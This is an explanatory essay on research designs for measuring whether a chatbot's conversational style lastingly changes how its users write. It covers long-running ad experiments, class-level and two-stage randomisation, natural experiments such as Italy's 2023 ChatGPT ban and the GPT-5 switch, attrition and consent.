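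Facebook has kept a comparison group for far longer. In an experiment that began in 2013, it showed no newsfeed ads to a random 0.5% of users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) describes how Facebook assigns people to a group when they join and never moves them, while new users keep entering both groups. In 2022 the researchers asked 53,083 people whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for various sums. The median amount they required was $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, which is not a significant difference. If that many chatbot users completed a writing task, split evenly between two styles, the trial could detect an effect of about *d* = 0.025. Recruiting them would be harder than recruiting for the survey, which took 9.6 million invitations, because a writing task takes more effort than a survey question.

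Advertising experiments also show how much a month-long trial can miss. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Pandora, an internet radio service, assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to ads as a month-long experiment would have suggested, according to a seminar abstract from the Toulouse School of Economics (2019). *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* found that in another Pandora experiment, the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise. Effects can also fade. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment in which a new page reduced page views by 3% in the first week but had no significant effect by the third. The effects of a chatbot's style could likewise grow or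 fade over time.

### Habit or immediate reaction

Even after a year, friendlier messages from the warm group might only be a reaction to the friendly reply that people have just read. Google's advertising researchers had a similar problem, and Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how they solved it. After months of treating two groups differently, they treat both the same. Any difference that remains must come from the groups' past. If *Y*(*s*, *h*) is the average outcome for people who now have style *s* and previously had style *h*, the two comparisons are

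$$\text{during the trial: } Y(\text{warm},\text{warm}) - Y(\text{curt},\text{curt})$$

$$\text{afterwards: } Y(\text{curt},\text{warm}) - Y(\text{curt},\text{curt})$$

If people who used to have the warm chatbot still write friendlier messages a month after everyone has switched to the curt one, they have probably formed a habit.

The drawback is that researchers learn nothing about lasting change until the end. Google's team therefore added a second comparison. Applied to chatbots, it would give the warm style for one day to a fresh random sample of people who normally have the curt one, and compare them with people who always have the warm one:

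$$Y(\text{warm},\text{warm}) - Y(\text{warm},\text{curt})$$

Both groups read warm replies that day, so they differ only in past exposure. In Google's studies, the resulting curves levelled off roughly exponentially, as the retention formula predicts for a constant dose. The method may work less well for chatbots, because users are much more likely to notice a chatbot becoming affectionate for one day than a change in search ads.

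### Randomising classes and workplaces

A trial that randomises individuals can underestimate the effect because of spillover between conditions. Randomising whole classes or workplaces reduces this problem. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026), which sets out a study lasting several years, describes this design as preferable because students in different conditions might otherwise share AI help.

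The cost is statistical. Classmates resemble one another, so 25 students from one class provide less information than 25 from different classes. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between classes rather than within them. With *m* students per class, the trial needs more people by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\times\text{ICC}$$

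With 200 classes of 25 and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. The 5,000 students then provide about as much statistical information as 2,270 independent participants, or 1,135 per group. By the 16/*d*² rule, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect is about *d* = 0.12, compared with 0.08 if the researchers had randomised 5,000 unconnected students.

Adding students to each class helps little. Even with unlimited students in the same 200 classes, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.09, whereas 400 classes of 25 would lower it to 0.08. A better way to save money is to collect a writing sample before the trial. If scores before and after correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score halves the unexplained variance and lowers the smallest detectable effect from 0.12 to roughly 0.085. Spillover could raise it again, because students who copy one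 another become more alike. If the ICC rose to 0.10, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.15 without that adjustment.

Randomising whole classes prevents spillover from hiding the effect, but does not measure the spillover itself. Two-stage randomisation does both. Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran set out the theory in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (2008), using vaccination, where one person's jab can protect a neighbour. The first lottery decides what share of people in each group get the treatment, and the second decides which people. For instance, researchers might give the warm chatbot to 80% of staff in half of the offices and to nobody in the other half, with everybody else getting the curt one. Suppose they then count how many unaided emails open with a friendly greeting:

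| Office | Staff with the warm chatbot | Staff with the curt chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 80% have the warm chatbot | 36% | 33% |
| Nobody has it | – | 30% |

Within the mixed offices, people with the warm chatbot use friendly greetings three percentage points more often than people with the curt one. But people with the curt chatbot in those offices also use them three points more often than people in offices where nobody has the warm one, and this second difference is the spillover. The whole effect on someone with the warm chatbot is therefore six points, twice what a comparison within offices would find. The method assumes that offices don't influence one another, and it needs many offices because researchers can only estimate spillover by comparing offices.

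Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, used this kind of design in a large Chinese hospital, with more than 10,000 outpatient visits in a month. They randomised physicians into groups, then gave half of one group's patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. Access reduced the chance of getting a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. The chatbot had no detectable effect on patients without access whose physicians also saw patients with access. However, only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot, so those physicians saw a user in about one visit in twelve. An office where most people have a warm chatbot would be a much stronger test of effects on people without one.

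The hospital chatbot changed content, since it warned patients about medicines and recommended tests, but the follow-up is still a useful model. Physicians' practice showed no lasting change after the experiment. In the following months, patients who had been offered access were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have diagnostic tests, down from 2.7 during the experiment, while the effect on prescriptions faded. One exposure can therefore affect some outcomes for longer than others, although Chen and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

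### Bans, outages and new models

Sometimes an outside event changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to how they write. On 31 March 2023, the Italian authorities banned ChatGPT over data privacy, and the service returned about four weeks later. Researchers can compare the change in Italy with the change over the same weeks in a country without a ban:

$$(\bar Y_{\text{Italy, after}} - \bar Y_{\text{Italy, before}}) - (\bar Y_{\text{France, after}} - \bar Y_{\text{France, before}})$$

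This removes any trend the two countries share. *Beyond Code* (2025), which compares software developers in Italy with those in France or Portugal, warns that differences between the countries' users could still bias the result.

The Italian studies measured work and money rather than style. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the short term, less experienced Italian users produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. An earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported fewer software releases in the first two working days of the ban and then a quick recovery. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues,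 2023) found that the shares of Italian firms more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse than those of less exposed firms.

Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT, which began in March 2023, could in principle show how much of a style's effect lasts after people stop using a chatbot. If 95% of the effect survived each day, about a quarter would remain when the service returned, and if 99% survived, about three-quarters would remain. But ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so little effect could have built up, and people could get around the ban with a VPN. A ban today would be more informative, but it would remove the chatbot's content along with its style.

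Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT outages to study the stock market in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, and Singapore Management University puts the fall in trading volume at roughly 10%. Outages could also help separate pasted chatbot text from people's own writing habits, because they are usually too short to change a habit. If em-dashes in online posts became rarer within an hour of ChatGPT going down, the missing ones had probably come from chatbots.

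The release of a new model looks more promising because it changes the style for millions of people on the same day. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default, and many users complained that the new model was cold. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treated the switch as a natural experiment and found that 78% of Japanese posts and 38% of English posts from the first 48 hours expressed attachment to the old model. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) found that Reddit threads about AI companions shifted abruptly from sharing creative work to discussing the change. These studies show how people reacted to losing a model, but they don't show whether the old model had changed how people wrote.

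Samples from before a release can also be very small. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compares Reddit posts from before and after several releases. Its shortest window before DeepSeek R1 had only 24 posts, so a single post could shift a percentage by four points.

The more serious difficulty is that a new model also gives different advice. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) put 14 scripted emotional conversations to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, five times each, and had a language model score the replies from 1 to 10. Average empathy was almost the same for all three, between 8.7 and 8.8. But the score for recognising a crisis rose from 8.4 with GPT-4o to 9.2 with GPT-5-mini, while the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.7 to 9.3. In one conversation, where a child gradually disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising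 the crisis in the early turns, and GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. A language model's ratings may miss differences in tone that users feel, but the changes in advice alone would confound a study of style. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that users noticed changes in substance too, complaining that the new model was less creative and unreliable for complex professional work.

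OpenAI also brought GPT-4o back for paying users, so those who missed it most could return to it. Changing the default personality setting while keeping the same model would be a cleaner natural experiment. Researchers would still have to compare the old and new replies claim by claim to check whether the content had changed too.

Staggered adoption by schools or firms offers many comparisons instead of one, as the spread of Globo did in Brazil. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* proposes giving every school the software, but in waves, which would measure the effect of having the software at all. To isolate style, researchers would need to give every school the same chatbot from the start and change only its style in waves. A lottery should set the order, because the most eager schools would probably go first if schools chose their own dates.

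### What to measure, and when

The main outcome should be language that participants produce without access to AI tools. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) randomly allowed or forbade students to use AI in one session, then had them all write an essay without it about a week later. A year-long trial could set supervised tasks of this kind every three months, such as an email to a friend, an email to a stranger and a short explanation. The order of topics should vary between participants, so that an unusually emotional topic in one round is not mistaken for a rise in warmth.

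Participants could also record a ten-minute conversation each time, with a partner who doesn't know which chatbot the participant uses. Since people adapt to their partners, each partner should talk to equal numbers of participants from each group.

The researchers should choose a few features of style before they see any results, and check that the two chatbots differ on them. If one chatbot hedges far more than the other but both write sentences of similar length, hedging is a sensible outcome to measure and sentence length is a useful check. A large difference in participants' sentence length would then suggest a cause other than copying. Google's team used checks of this kind, called negative controls, and also tested whether larger doses had larger effects.

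Friends and colleagues could rate how warm or patient the participant has been lately. They can notice changes that word counts miss, but their own standards may shift if they pick up the participant's manner. Strangers who rate the recordings in random order, without knowing the date or the chatbot, would apply a steadier standard.

Researchers should measure exposure with logs, because people recall their use badly. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* gave each student a ChatGPT account and recorded its activity. It also surveyed students about their use, which could pick up tools that the account did not cover.

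Follow-up after exposure ends is what measures retention. The table shows how much of an effect would remain at three possible dates.

| Share surviving each day | After 2 weeks | After 10 weeks | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 49% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 87% | 49% | 16% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 93% | 83% |

Researchers need at least two follow-up dates. A single follow-up at six months would miss an effect that halves every two weeks, and a single follow-up at two weeks could hardly distinguish the last two rows. Participants will keep using chatbots in the meantime, so both groups should then have the same chatbot style.

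### People who leave

Style can influence who stays in a trial. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a test of a modified AI assistant against the existing version, with about 6,700 users per group. The share still using the assistant after seven days was 2.6 percentage points higher with the modified version. Suppose a trial compares a curt chatbot with a warm one, and after a year 50% of the curt group and 52.6% of the warm group remain. The extra people then make up about 5% of those left in the warm group. If they score one standard deviation below the rest on some measure, the groups will differ by about *d* = 0.05 even if the style has changed nobody, and many plausible slow effects are no larger than that.

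Simionato, Wang and Tonon (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, warn of a similar mistake in business, where a change can look harmless among the remaining users even though it has driven others away. The remedy is to keep measuring everyone, including people who have stopped using the chatbot, and to compare the groups as the lottery originally assigned them. It makes sense to pay participants for the writing tasks rather than for using the chatbot.

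Keeping participants for a year would still be difficult. In Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial, 28 of 183 people dropped out, but only three of them in the final week. Even at the final week's rate, only about a third of the original participants would remain after a year. Differences in who answers also matter. Among people who saw the survey invitation in the Facebook study, 3.1% of those without ads completed the survey, compared with 2.4% of those with ads.

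### Other chatbots, updates and settings

Participants may use chatbots outside the trial. If half of the chatbot text each participant reads comes from other services, the difference in exposure between the groups is half as large as planned. If the effect also halves, the trial needs four times as many people. Researchers can ask participants to share their logs from other services, or work with employers that allow only one chatbot.

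A provider will probably update its model during the year. If both groups get the update on the same day, the comparison is still fair, but the same instruction to be warm may make the model more or less warm than before. Asking both groups' chatbots the same set of questions every month would reveal this. An open model like the one Kirk and colleagues used can stay the same throughout, although participants may lose interest as other chatbots improve.

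Some users will change the style themselves. The safest analysis compares everyone by assigned style, whatever they later chose. That measures the effect of a default, which is often what a company or regulator wants to know, but it understates the effect of actually having the style. Suppose 90% of people assigned the warm style keep it and 30% of those assigned the curt one switch to warm. The lottery has then changed the style for 60% of people. If the groups differ by *d* = 0.06, the estimate for those people is

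$$\frac{0.06}{0.90-0.30} = 0.10$$

Chen and colleagues made the same adjustment for patients who ignored the chatbot, and their estimate for prescriptions grew from 4.6 to 27 percentage points. The adjustment is based on the assumptions that the assignment affects people only through the style they end up with, and that nobody switches just to defy it. Workers can also ignore AI help. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a customer service trial at the Chinese company Alibaba, 17.9% of the staff offered an AI assistant never used it.

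With five features of style, four tasks and two dates, researchers would have 40 results to test. If the style had no effect, they could expect two to be significant by chance. Kirk and colleagues corrected their tests to limit the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. A simpler approach is to name five main outcomes in advance and divide the usual 5% significance threshold by five. The trial then needs about 50% more people to have the same chance of detecting a given effect.

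### Consent and access to company data

Participants can consent to a trial of style without learning its exact hypothesis. Researchers could tell them that they will get one of several conversational styles for a year, can switch or leave at any time, and will get a full explanation at the end. Kirk and colleagues obtained ethics approval and informed consent, and monitored participants throughout. By contrast, no ethics board reviewed the study of Facebook ads.

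A trial can affect people who never signed up for it. Participants' colleagues may pick up the chatbot's style, and friends who appear in recordings should consent separately. In schools, parents would usually have to consent too. Ending the exposure could also upset people who have grown attached to a warm chatbot. *The GPT-4o Shock* recommends changing models gradually, with a period when both are available. That would be kinder, but it would give researchers a less exact date from which to measure retention.

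Companies also control most of the data. Five of the seven researchers on the Facebook study worked for Meta during the research, and Rebecca Hicke did her work on Copilot as a Microsoft intern. Hicke and Tomlinson could not release the conversations and published only aggregates covering more than 200 users. These limits protect privacy but keep outsiders from checking the data for things the researchers didn't measure, such as hedging.

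European law has begun to change this. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot so designated, and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). Its search function must now meet duties that include risk assessments, independent audits and data access (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of that function in the EU (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*).

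The Act lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks in the EU. Harm to users' mental wellbeing fits its list of risks better than a change in how often people hedge, and conversations that don't involve a search may fall outside the designation. The Act also doesn't require companies to run new experiments, so the most useful request might be for records of tests OpenAI has already run, if any randomly assigned users to different tones.
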